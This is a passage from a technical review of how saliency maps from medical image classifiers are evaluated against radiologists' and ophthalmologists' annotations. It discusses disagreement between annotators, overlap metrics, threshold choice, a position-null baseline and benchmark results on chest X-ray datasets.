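The largest of these efforts is *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020), in which 17 radiologists, each with at least eight years of experience, marked 18,000 X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. They drew boxes around 22 kinds of finding, without any clinical information about the patients. Three of them worked independently on each of the 15,000 training images, and the published file keeps their boxes separate. For the 3,000 test images, two more experienced radiologists then reviewed the first three readers' boxes, discussed the disagreements and agreed on a final version. This probably gives better boxes, but the test file contains only the final version, so users can't see where the readers disagreed.

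The procedure may change the result a good deal. Interstitial lung disease (a group of diseases that inflame or scar the lung tissue) appears in 1.0% of the training images by majority vote and in 7.4% of the reviewed test images. For calcification, the figures are 1.2% and 6.5%. Yet the share of images with no finding is nearly the same, at 71% and 68%. A majority vote drops any finding that only one of three readers marked, whereas a reviewer can keep it. The test patients were also younger, with a median age, where known, of 32, compared with 44 in the training set, but one would expect younger patients to have less calcification and scarring.

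Even a set of this size has few examples of some diseases. Only 18 of the 3,000 test images show a pneumothorax.

Two datasets made for public competitions each cover a single finding, and both reuse images from ChestX-ray14. The RSNA Pneumonia dataset has boxes around opacities that may indicate pneumonia, which doctors do not diagnose from an X-ray alone. The SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax dataset has pixel outlines, which fit the thin, curved shape of a pneumothorax much better than boxes.

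### Who annotated the retinal images

The Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD) contains 516 graded fundus photographs, 81 of which have outlines. The outlines cover microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. DiaRetDB1 is better suited to studying disagreement between annotators because it had four working independently.

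Ayhan and colleagues made their own reference annotations for OCT. An ophthalmologist outlined the fluid on 73 slices that a different specialist had graded for active disease.

| Set | Images with marks | Form of the marks | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 880 X-rays | 984 boxes, 8 findings | One radiologist per box, who saw the keyword first |
| CheXlocalize | 584 X-rays | Outlines, 10 findings | Two radiologists for the reference; three others for the human benchmark |
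| VinDr-CXR, training | 15,000 X-rays, most of them normal | Boxes, 22 findings | Three radiologists independently |
| VinDr-CXR, test | 3,000 X-rays, most of them normal | Boxes, 22 findings | Three radiologists, then two senior reviewers |
| IDRiD | 81 fundus photographs | Outlines, 4 types of lesion and the optic disc | Clinicians |
| OCT set of Ayhan and colleagues | 73 slices | Outlines, 2 types of fluid | One ophthalmologist |

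### How far radiologists agree

Qiu used CheXlocalize to compare two groups of experts on 1,294 cases, each a finding that both groups had marked on the same image. The benchmark group's outline was usually smaller than the reference outline. The median ratio of its area to the reference outline's was 0.68, and it was larger in only 14.7% of cases. In another 40 cases, only one group had marked the finding.

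The difference in size limits the score that the human benchmark can reach. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a benchmark outline has 0.68 times the area of the reference outline, the IoU is at most 0.68, which it reaches when the benchmark outline lies entirely inside the reference. Two experts can therefore agree completely on where the disease is and still score well below 1.

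Neither group is necessarily more accurate. Qiu found no description of anyone reconciling different readers' outlines, and tested what happens when the groups swap roles. In one version of the test, the benchmark group's boxes did better than control boxes of the same size, placed without regard to the disease, on seven of eight findings. When the reference group's boxes were tested instead, they did better than the controls on four.

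A more direct way to check annotations is to ask other experts whether the marks are right. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues audited MS-CXR, a set of boxes around the visible evidence for eight findings on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Two radiologists on the research team each rated 120 boxes, 15 per finding. They could rate a box accurate (it covers the primary location of the finding), partial (it misses important regions or includes a lot of unrelated anatomy) or inaccurate, or say that they could not tell.

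Of 120 boxes, one radiologist rated 58 accurate (48%) and the other 47 (39%). Both rated the same 40 accurate, a third of the sample, and there were 55 that neither rated accurate, so they agreed on 95. They would have agreed on about 60 by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.58. The radiologists disagreed with each other less often than with the people who had drawn the boxes.

The boxes that failed include partial ones, so these figures do not mean that most of the boxes are in the wrong place. The raters judged each box separately, even when a finding had several. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and a box on each side, each box alone is partial because it misses the disease in the other lung.

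The results also depended heavily on the finding. Both radiologists accepted all 15 boxes for cardiomegaly, where the box only has to contain the heart. Without those boxes, the shares they accepted fall to 41% and 30%. For oedema, neither radiologist accepted more than one box.

When Ghulam and colleagues had a radiologist rate heat maps, oedema had the highest average rating of any finding, 4.33 out of 5. They attribute this to its distinct shape on the X-ray. A simpler explanation is that oedema often affects large parts of both lungs, so almost any bright spot over the lungs falls on it, but a single box can rarely enclose it. If so, a radiologist could rate a map highly even though it scores badly against a box.

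Lotfinia and colleagues also tested whether the boxes contain the evidence that radiologists use. Two radiologists read 100 X-rays with and without a black rectangle over the box. Covering the box changed 38% of one reader's correct answers and 13% of the other's. For boxes that the first reader had rated accurate, the shares were 62% and 24%. The second reader had rated no boxes, so that reader's higher share is some evidence that the ratings identified the better ones.

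Even so, the second reader gave the right answer about three times out of four when an accurate box was covered. Some of these answers may have been guesses, because the reader was told to make a best judgement from the rest of the image. Others were probably based on signs of disease outside the box. A classifier can learn the same signs, and a faithful map would then mark areas that the annotators left out.

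Radiologists also disagree about whether a finding is present. In the same study, two of them gave the same answer on 81% of 200 X-rays. Half of these X-rays showed the finding, according to the reference labels. On a harder set of 80 X-rays, all with a marked finding, three radiologists detected 59%, 74% and 81% of the findings. The researchers had chosen many of these cases because AI systems got them wrong, so the rates would be higher in ordinary practice.

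### Missed and disputed lesions on retinal images

Retinal lesions are often smaller and more numerous than findings on chest X-rays, so they are easy to leave out. On one IDRiD photograph, Ayhan and colleagues saw that their networks' maps marked two haemorrhages that the annotators had not outlined. They suggest that the annotators may not have finished the most heavily diseased photographs. This is plausible, since a severely affected retina can have dozens of lesions, but Ayhan and colleagues give only examples, not a count. Someone would have to annotate the 81 photographs again to find out how many lesions were missed.

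Their OCT slices show a similar problem with small pockets of fluid. On two of the 73 slices, the ophthalmologist outlined tiny amounts of subretinal fluid, but the specialist who graded the slices had recorded no active disease. The networks, which were trained on the specialist's grades, also gave these two slices low average probabilities of active disease, 0.07 and 0.14. Yet the networks' maps were bright in and around some of the outlined fluid.

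The two experts disagreed on just 2 of 73 slices, but the comparison could detect only disagreement about whether fluid was present. Only one of them drew outlines, so the data can't show whether they would have drawn the same pocket at very different sizes. Ayhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders vary a lot, especially when drawing outlines, and recommend using several readers. They excluded the two disputed slices from their analysis, which removed two of the hardest cases.

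Annotators leave out some areas on purpose. The ophthalmologist outlined fluid but not the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina. The networks also used the fovea, possibly because fluid changes its shape. On the fundus photographs, Ayhan and colleagues excluded the optic disc from their main comparison, although abnormal new vessels can grow there in advanced diabetic retinopathy. A map that marked those vessels would have scored lower as a result.

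### What this does to a map's score

An incomplete annotation can make a better map score worse. Suppose a photograph shows six haemorrhages of equal size, and the annotator outlines four. A map that marks exactly those four has an IoU of 1, while a map that marks all six has an IoU of 4/6, or 0.67, because the two haemorrhages the annotator left out count as errors. If the second map's brightest point is on one of those two, the map also fails a test based only on that point.

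Outlines drawn larger than the lesion favour blurry maps. For example, if a lesion covers 100 pixels, a precise map of exactly those pixels has an IoU of 1 against an exact outline, while a blurry map that covers 300 pixels, including the whole lesion, has an IoU of 0.33. If the annotator instead outlines an area of 147 pixels around the lesion, the scores become 0.68 and 0.49, and the precise map loses most of its advantage. The reference outlines in CheXlocalize also tend to be about 47% larger than the benchmark group's.

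A human benchmark helps in interpreting a map's IoU. A score of 0.5 looks poor on a scale that runs to 1, but a second radiologist may do no better on the same finding. A map can beat the benchmark by matching the reference annotators' drawing habits more closely than the second radiologist does, especially if researchers have tuned the size of its bright area on outlines by those same annotators.

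Agreement between experts does not rule out shared errors. In CheXlocalize, both groups of experts started from the same image-level labels, so a wrong label could lead both to outline a disease that was not there.

ChestX-ray14 has no human benchmark, and Ayhan and colleagues compared their retinal maps with a single set of outlines. In either case, a low score may be due to the map or the annotation, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

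## How is a map scored against an expert's marks?

A score compares the region a map highlights with the region an expert marked. Most measures need both regions to have definite boundaries, so software first keeps only the map pixels whose values reach a threshold. In the formulas below, M is the region that remains, L is the expert's region, and |M| is the number of pixels in M.

Suppose an expert outlines a square lesion of 20 by 20 pixels (400 pixels) on an image of 320 by 320. One map highlights a square of 40 by 40 pixels (1,600 pixels) centred on the lesion. Another highlights only a square of 10 by 10 pixels (100 pixels) inside the lesion.

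### Overlap: IoU and Dice

With ∩ for the pixels that two regions share and ∪ for all the pixels they cover, intersection over union is

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Two very different maps can have the same intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the map's region and the expert's mark divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a lesion covers 400 pixels. A 1,600-pixel region that contains the whole lesion has an IoU of 400/1,600, or 0.25. A 100-pixel region inside the lesion has an IoU of 100/400, which is also 0.25. A doctor would see a vague patch around the lesion in the first case and a small spot inside it in the second.

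The Dice score divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas:

Dice = 2|M ∩ L| / (|M| + |L|)

This is 800/2,000 for the large region and 200/500 for the small one, or 0.4 for both. Dice equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two measures rank maps of the same image in the same order. Dice is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, so a Dice score of 0.4 in one paper is a worse result than an IoU of 0.4 in another.

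A soft version of Dice uses the map's values directly, without a threshold. Ayhan and colleagues scored their retinal maps with the loss

D = 1 − 2 Σᵢ RᵢSᵢ / (Σᵢ Rᵢ² + Σᵢ Sᵢ²)

where Rᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, between 0 and 1, and Sᵢ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. If the map also contains only zeros and ones, this is one minus the ordinary Dice score. For a graded map, imagine a value of 1 in the central 10 by 10 pixels of the lesion, 0.6 in the rest of the lesion, 0.3 in the rest of the 40 by 40 square, and 0 elsewhere. The soft Dice score is 560/716, or 0.78, and the loss is 0.22. To reach a loss of zero, a map must have the value 1 everywhere in the lesion, so a map loses points if it is brighter in the middle of a lesion than at the edge.

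Many papers report localisation accuracy instead of the average IoU. This is the share of findings whose IoU reaches a chosen cut-off. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that with a cut-off of 0.5, an IoU of 49.9% and an IoU of 1% both count as failures. On a standard set of bird photographs, published accuracies had reached 98.45%, which made the problem look solved, but the IoU was still only 73.12%. The paper recommends reporting both measures.

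### Precision, recall and the curve between them

Pixel precision is the share of the highlighted region that is diseased, and pixel recall is the share of the lesion that the map highlights:

Precision = |M ∩ L| / |M|

Recall = |M ∩ L| / |L|

Precision and recall distinguish the two maps, which have the same IoU and Dice scores. The large region has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, and the small region has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. A radiologist who examines the large region will see the whole lesion along with three times as much healthy tissue. With the small region, the radiologist will see only disease but will have to find the other three quarters of the lesion unaided.

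Both numbers depend on the threshold. A lower threshold enlarges the region, which can only raise recall and usually lowers precision. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, therefore calculated precision and recall at every threshold and summarised them as the area under the precision-recall curve:

Area = Σₗ Precision(τₗ) · (Recall(τₗ) − Recall(τₗ₋₁))

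where the thresholds τₗ run from high to low. The graded map gets a perfect 1, because every pixel in the lesion has a higher value than every pixel outside it. This area measures only the order of the values, so a faint map can do as well as a bright one.

A map of random values has an area under the precision-recall curve of about the lesion's share of the image, because at any threshold about that share of the highlighted pixels falls on the lesion. In the example, this chance level is 400/102,400, or 0.004. A score of 0.1 would be about 25 times chance here, but no better than chance for a finding that fills a tenth of the image. Comparing scores for a nodule and an enlarged heart therefore requires knowing how large each finding is.

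The better-known ROC curve plots recall against the share of healthy pixels that the map highlights by mistake. The area under it is always 0.5 for a map that does no better than chance. This curve makes maps of small lesions look better than they are. The large region wrongly includes 1,200 of the 102,000 healthy pixels, or 1.2%, so the area under its ROC curve is 0.99, even though three quarters of the region is healthy tissue. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) chose the precision-recall curve for this reason in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*.

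### Points, boxes and patches

The hit rate ignores the extent of the highlighted region and uses only the map's highest point:

Hit rate = (number of findings whose highest point lies in L) / (number of findings)

The small region always scores a hit, because its highest point must be inside the lesion. The large region scores a hit only if its peak falls on the lesion, and the chance of that is one in four if the peak is equally likely to be anywhere in the square. A blurry map still scores a hit if its peak is on the lesion, so the hit rate is a fair test of whether a map would direct a doctor's attention to the right place. But a hit is easy to score when the finding is large.

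When the reference annotation is a box, researchers usually put a box around the map's region too and calculate the IoU of the two boxes. *ChestX-ray8* (2017), which introduced the collection that later grew into ChestX-ray14, also used a more lenient measure, intersection over the predicted box (IoBB):

IoBB = |predicted box ∩ reference box| / |predicted box|

This is the precision of a box. The large region scores 0.25 and the small one 1. The paper used this measure because its maps were coarse, with 32 by 32 cells for X-rays of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and often produced boxes larger than the radiologist's. It describes a cut-off of 0.25 as allowing a box twice as wide and twice as high as the reference, as in the example here. The measure's weakness is that even a tiny box scores 1 if it lies inside the finding. Qiu therefore accepts that one method beats another only if it also does so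 on IoU.

On fundus photographs, lesions can be tiny and scattered, and a single box would enclose mostly healthy retina. Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025), in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, divided the photograph into patches of 33 by 33 pixels and measured precision over patches:

Patch precision = (highlighted patches that contain a lesion) / (highlighted patches)

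The patch size matches the receptive field of one of their networks. The small region scores 1 wherever the grid falls. If a patch counts as highlighted whenever the region touches it, the large region's score depends on the grid's position. When four patches meet at the centre of the lesion, all four contain part of it, and the precision is 1. When the lesion lies within one patch and the region just reaches the eight patches around it, the precision is 1/9, or 0.11. The measure is also lenient for small lesions, since a patch with a single four-pixel microaneurysm counts as correct even though the lesion fills less than 2% of it. Lesions that the map misses entirely do not lower the score.

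| Measure | Large region (40 × 40) | Small region (10 × 10) | Clinical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.25 | Could the region replace a hand-drawn outline, for example to measure fluid? |
| Dice | 0.4 | 0.4 | The same |
| Pixel precision | 0.25 | 1 | How much of the bright area is diseased? |
| Pixel recall | 1 | 0.25 | How much of the disease is bright? |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.25 | 0.25 | Are diseased pixels brighter than healthy ones? |
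| Hit rate | Depends on the peak | Hit | Does the brightest point lead the doctor to the disease? |
| IoBB | 0.25 | 1 | How much of the box is diseased? |
| Patch precision | 0.11 to 1 | 1 | How many of the marked places are worth a closer look? |

### Choosing the threshold

The large and small regions could come from the same map and classifier, with only the threshold changed. If software keeps everything above 0.2 in the graded map, the result is the 40 by 40 square, with an IoU of 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 gives exactly the lesion, with an IoU of 1, and a threshold of 0.8 gives the 10 by 10 square, with an IoU of 0.25 again.

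Researchers set the threshold in three ways. They can fix it at a share of the map's maximum or range, or compute it for each map with Otsu's method, which requires no annotations. They can also choose the value that scores best on annotated images.

A fixed threshold favours some methods over others, because maps differ in how steeply their values fall away from the peak. Choe and colleagues tested five methods published as improvements on class activation mapping, and found that much of the apparent progress had come from thresholds and tuning. On bird photographs, the published accuracy, which also required the right class, had risen from 49.4% to 62.3%. They gave every method the same annotated images for tuning and scored it on localisation alone, using the best threshold for boxes and the area under the precision-recall curve for pixel outlines. Averaged over three collections of photographs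 and three networks, the best of the five was only 0.2 percentage points ahead of class activation mapping.

Tuning a threshold requires annotated images that are separate from the test images, and these are often unavailable. All the boxes in ChestX-ray14 belong to its test set, so tuning on them means using the test annotations. Ayhan and colleagues did the same with their retinal outlines.

Qiu used chest X-rays to measure the effect of the threshold. The classifier was a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14, and the test used all 984 boxes. Each threshold is a fraction of the range between the map's lowest and highest values.

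| Map | Threshold | Median area of predicted box, relative to reference | Share with IoU above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 0.50 | 5.92 | 0.527 | 0.305 | 0.141 |
| Class activation map | 0.70 | 2.09 | 0.588 | 0.373 | 0.071 |
| Class activation map | 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.586 | 0.359 | 0.059 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 2.80 | 0.569 | 0.353 | 0.123 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 1.78 | 0.581 | 0.366 | 0.073 |
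| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.36 | 0.578 | 0.354 | 0.053 |

Raising the threshold for class activation maps from 0.5 to 0.7 improved accuracy at the loose cut-off of 0.1 and halved it at the strict cut-off of 0.5. A paper could therefore make either threshold look better by choosing the cut-off.

The sizes of the boxes help to explain this. At a threshold of 0.5, the typical box has 5.92 times the area of the reference box, so its IoU cannot exceed 1/5.92, or 0.17, even if it contains the whole finding. It can therefore pass the loose cut-off but not the strict one. The boxes that pass the strict cut-off probably belong to large findings, such as an enlarged heart, and a higher threshold makes these boxes too small.

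Grad-CAM also appears in the table to localise better than class activation mapping at the usual threshold of 0.5, probably because that threshold falls at a different value on each map. On Qiu's classifiers, Grad-CAM is the class activation map with its negative values set to zero, which changes the range and so the threshold value. If a class activation map runs from −4 to 6, the halfway point is 1. With the negative values set to zero, it is 3, and the region is smaller. When the thresholds give boxes of similar size (1.45 and 1.36 times the reference), the accuracies differ by less than one percentage point at every cut-off.

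### From region to box, and from boxes to an average

A region above a threshold can consist of several separate pieces, so scoring needs a rule for which of them to box. A common rule boxes only the largest piece, but for a patient with pneumonia in both lungs, that box can cover only one side. *ChestX-ray8* rescaled each map to run from 0 to 255, cut it at 60 and again at 180, and drew a box around every isolated piece. Choe and colleagues began with the largest-piece rule, which assumes that the object is big. They later replaced it with one that compares all the predicted boxes with all the reference boxes and takes the best match.

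Qiu tried drawing the box around the map's largest piece, around the piece containing its peak, and around all its pieces together. Accuracy at an IoU of 0.1 varied by only 0.021 for class activation maps and 0.012 for Grad-CAM, because these smooth maps mostly form a single blob. The choice of box mattered far more for Qiu's own method, PACE, which multiplies the class activation map by a second map showing how unusual each part of the X-ray is. PACE maps break into scattered pieces, and their accuracy was 0.636 with the largest piece, 0.440 with all the pieces and 0.420 with the piece containing the peak. PACE beat both standard methods when the box enclosed the largest piece, but did worse than both under the other two rules.

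The results for individual boxes can be combined into one score by pooling them or by averaging over findings. Pooling counts every box equally, so findings with more boxes have more influence. ChestX-ray14 has between 79 and 180 boxes per finding, and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) counts more than twice as much as nodules in a pooled score. Averaging over findings takes the mean of the accuracies for each finding, so every finding counts equally. For Qiu's class activation maps, the pooled accuracy was 0.527 and the average over findings was 0.484. Both used the same threshold and an IoU cut-off of 0.1, so the difference comes only from how the results were combined.

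Choe and colleagues' pixel measure counts the pixels of all images together, so a large object outweighs a small one. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) calculates the area under the curve separately for each class and averages the results, giving every class equal weight. For boxes, it averages the accuracies at IoU cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the result depends less on any one cut-off.

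### What a guess would score

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so Choe and colleagues built a baseline that involves no learning and gives every photograph the same map, a round bright blob at the centre. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the baseline's boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 for 52.5% of the images, against an average of 63.5% for class activation maps. On the bird photographs, the figures were 59.7% and 68.8%.

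Chest X-rays are even more uniform, since every film shows the heart and lungs in roughly the same place. Arun and colleagues averaged all the expert annotations in their training and validation images and used the result as the map for every test image. This average map shows where the disease usually is but contains no information about the individual patient. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.142 for pneumothorax outlines and 0.465 for pneumonia boxes. Only one of the eight saliency methods they tested did significantly better than the average map on either set. The map's areas under the ROC curve look respectable, at 0.730 for pneumothorax and 0.886 for pneumonia, where chance is 0.5.

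A fixed average differs from a saliency map in size and shape as well as position, so a comparison between them tests several things at once. Qiu's position null tests position alone, in these steps:

1. Draw a box around the largest piece of the map that lies above half its range, and note the width and height.
2. Make three control boxes with the same width and height. One is a shifted copy of the map's box, one has a random position, and one sits at the centre of the image.
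3. Score all four boxes against the radiologist's box in the same way, and calculate the accuracy of each for every finding.
4. For each finding, keep the control that did best.
5. Compare the map with that control on the same reference boxes, using McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where one passes and the other fails.
6. Apply a stricter standard of significance to allow for the number of findings tested, and count a win only if it occurs in all three training runs of the classifier.

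A map beats the null when its box matches the expert's marks better than a guessed box would. Accuracy may be high even when the map doesn't beat the null, but then there is no good evidence that the accuracy comes from finding the disease.

### How maps do against the position null

The result is clearest for cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart. At an IoBB cut-off of 0.1, a control box as large as the class activation map's box succeeded on every X-ray with the condition, even though it was placed without reference to the patient's heart. *ChestX-ray8* had reported 99.3% accuracy for cardiomegaly at the same cut-off, the highest of its eight findings. Qiu excluded cardiomegaly from the count of wins, leaving seven findings. Without it, the average accuracy of class activation maps fell from 0.490 to 0.417.

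Guesses did well on the other findings too. With IoU as the measure and a cut-off of 0.1, class activation maps had an average accuracy of 0.484 over all eight findings, and the best controls had 0.371. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 0.533 and 0.363. The controls kept roughly 70 to 75% of the maps' accuracy without any information about where the map was bright. Box size helps explain this. A reference box covers about 8% of the X-ray, so a box six times as large covers nearly half of it. If the larger box contains the reference box, its IoU is about 0.17, which is above the cut-off.

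| Boxes tested | ChestX-ray14, IoBB | ChestX-ray14, IoU | CheXlocalize, IoBB | CheXlocalize, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation maps | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| Radiologists (human benchmark group) | – | – | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Radiologists, with the groups swapped | – | – | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The table gives the number of findings on which each set of boxes beat the null at a cut-off of 0.1, with maps from DenseNet-121. The total number of findings varies because Qiu dropped any finding on which the control was close to perfect. Two other networks gave similar results on ChestX-ray14, and the standard maps beat the null on two to four of the seven findings across all three networks. On CheXlocalize, where Qiu converted the radiologists' outlines into 2,744 boxes, Grad-CAM's average accuracy by IoBB was 0.598, slightly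 below the 0.606 of its best controls.

A map with low accuracy can still give information about position. Grad-CAM passed on only 13% of nodules by IoBB. But the map and the control gave different results in 7 to 10 cases, depending on the training run, and the map was right in all of them. Nodules are small and can appear almost anywhere in the lungs, so a guess rarely finds one. Finding one nodule in eight is therefore better evidence that a map can locate disease than finding every enlarged heart, whose position is easy to guess.

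### Can anyone beat the null?

We would learn little about a map from its failure on this test if radiologists also failed, so Qiu also ran the test on the two groups of radiologists in CheXlocalize, using each group's boxes in turn as the predictions. The last two rows of the table give the results. When a single box enclosed all the pieces of an outline, the benchmark group won on five of seven findings and the other group on four of seven. Depending on these choices, radiologists won on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, and the maps won on two or three.

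Radiologists can pass the test, but the gap between them and the maps varies a lot. It is widest for IoU with the benchmark group as predictor, where radiologists pass on seven findings and the maps on three. With the groups swapped, radiologists pass on four and class activation maps on three. The radiologists also had an easier task, because they knew which findings were present and Qiu left out the cases that only one group had marked, a kind of selection the maps did not benefit from.

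The swap also shows a problem with comparing counts of wins. The radiologists' count by IoU fell from seven to four when the group that drew larger outlines became the predictor, which Qiu attributes to the size of the boxes. A large control box is more likely to overlap the disease by chance, so it is harder to beat. This weakens Qiu's argument that counts of wins, unlike differences in accuracy, are comparable between methods because each box is compared with controls of its own size. Qiu ran the null on maps at a threshold of 0.5, where class activation maps produce boxes about six times too large, so a higher threshold might well have given these maps more wins.

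The test can also miss a modest advantage over guessing because there are only 79 to 180 boxes per finding. Choosing the best of three controls after seeing the results makes the test stricter still. In Qiu's simulations, a map with no advantage over the controls won about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 2% if the control had been chosen in advance. The counts are therefore minimums, and the maps may still locate a finding better than chance even without a win.

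The study has a single author, and no other team has yet repeated the test. It covers only two standard saliency methods, class activation maps and Grad-CAM, which produce nearly the same map on these networks. The classifiers used small images of 224 by 224 pixels. Qiu also tested their own method, PACE, which beat the null on four to seven of the seven ChestX-ray14 findings, but Qiu had designed it with the same boxes used to score it. That concern applies much less to class activation maps and Grad-CAM, which Qiu did not design. The two collections, annotated by different radiologists, also gave similar counts for both methods.

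## Do saliency maps find disease on chest X-rays?

Saliency maps nearly always highlight an enlarged heart. They highlight pneumonia and fluid around the lungs less reliably, and usually miss nodules and thickened pleura. In both studies that compared maps with a human benchmark, radiologists located the findings better overall. The gap depends on the finding, the network and the type of map.

### Eight methods on pneumothorax and pneumonia

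Arun and colleagues published one of the first broad comparisons in a journal in 2021. They trained some networks to identify whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax and others, on a separate dataset, to identify whether it showed pneumonia. They trained the pneumothorax networks on 8,646 X-rays, of which 1,931 showed the disease, and the pneumonia networks on 12,039, of which 4,870 did.

The team then computed eight kinds of saliency map on the test images and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve. Seven were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, smoothed Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. The eighth, XRAI, divides the image into regions, adds up the Integrated Gradients values in each region and ranks the regions by their totals.

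For comparison, the team used the average map of the experts' marks described earlier. They also trained two networks directly on those marks, a U-Net to outline pneumothorax and a RetinaNet to draw boxes around pneumonia.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax outlines | Pneumonia boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the experts' marks | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best saliency method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
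| Average map, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (worst saliency method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI was the only method that beat the average map. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average map, even though it shows only where pneumothoraces usually occur and uses nothing from the patient's own X-ray. The other four methods were significantly worse than the average map.

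XRAI may lead partly because its maps give whole regions the same value. The measure depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a map of scattered dots scores badly even if most of the dots are on the lesion. XRAI's maps also changed surprisingly little when Arun and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, so a good XRAI score isn't strong evidence that the classifier has found the disease.

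XRAI's results also varied greatly between patients. For pneumothorax, they averaged 0.224 with a standard deviation of 0.240, so the method marked some cases well and many hardly at all.

All eight methods did significantly worse than the networks trained on the experts' marks. This matters to anyone who wants to use a classifier's maps in place of outlines, but it doesn't show that the classifiers learned badly, because they never received those marks. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to detect or outline the disease if the user needs its location. Even the U-Net scored only 0.404, so pneumothorax is hard for any method to locate.

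### Ten findings and a human benchmark

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared saliency maps with human performance, which the average map and the trained networks don't show. It used CheXlocalize, a set of outlines the team drew up for X-rays from Stanford. The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients.

The researchers tested Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps differently) on three convolutional networks: DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4. They also tested layer-wise relevance propagation, occlusion, Eigen-CAM and DeepLIFT, but only on DenseNet-121. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern shared by the final feature maps, and DeepLIFT traces how the network's activity differs from its activity on a reference image. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally localised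 disease best, so they compared that combination with the radiologists in detail.

Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% lower than the human benchmark's (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). These are relative differences, so if the radiologists' average IoU had been 0.50, Grad-CAM's would have been 0.38.

The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% below the benchmark and its hit rate 65.9% below. Grad-CAM was much worse than radiologists at finding these lesions, but the test set contained few of them, so the size of the hit rate gap is uncertain (confidence interval 35.3% to 91.7%).

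Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the human benchmark for two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue in which fluid or other material has replaced the air). For consolidation, its IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. The gap probably reflects the size of the outlines more than how well each located the disease. The benchmark radiologists drew smaller outlines, which lowered their IoU, while a large, coarse map can overlap a large reference outline better. On hit rate, Grad-CAM didn't significantly beat the radiologists on any finding and was significantly worse on seven.

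The radiologists' IoU was also modest, with a best of 0.720 for cardiomegaly. They largely agreed on the location of findings, though not on their exact outlines. They put their point inside the reference outline more than 90% of the time for cardiomegaly, an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest, which includes the heart), pneumothorax and support devices.

#### Support devices: a good classifier with poor maps

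The classifier was very good at recognising support devices, such as pacemakers, breathing tubes and chest drains. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.969, which means it gives a random X-ray with a device a higher score than a random X-ray without one about 97% of the time. But Grad-CAM's IoU for devices was only 0.163, and the highest point of its map was on a device in only 35.5% of cases.

Some of these misses could be near misses, because tubes and wires are thin and a coarse Grad-CAM cell covers much more than a wire. Doctors still have reason to be cautious about these maps, because a classifier can be right almost every time about whether something is present while its map points to the wrong place in most cases.

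#### What the comparison left out

Saporta and colleagues calculated IoU only where both the map and the reference radiologists had marked the finding, to avoid penalising a map for a wrong diagnosis. This favoured the maps by excluding both false alarms and missed findings. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) uses the same CheXlocalize images and outlines but includes these errors in its average IoU, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

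The published maps are averages over many saved versions of each network. Maps from a single version had a lower IoU on all ten findings and a lower hit rate on six, so a hospital that runs only one version should expect worse maps than the published ones.

Saporta and colleagues also reported that maps localised better when the classifier was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 between probability and IoU over all findings. Part of this correlation comes from how they scored the maps. They emptied the map whenever the probability fell below a cut-off, so diseased images below it had an IoU of zero, and false alarms also scored zero. When they used hits instead of IoU and kept only X-rays on which the finding was present, confidence and localisation were related for four of the ten findings.

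### Hit rates at three groups of hospitals

Both of these studies tested classifiers on images from the same collection as the training images. Chapagai and colleagues (November 2026) trained their classifiers on ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and also tested them on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They computed Grad-CAM maps for a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer.

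| Test images | Findings | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, findings with a human benchmark | 520 | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| Stanford, all marked findings | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 | – |
| NIH | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 | – |
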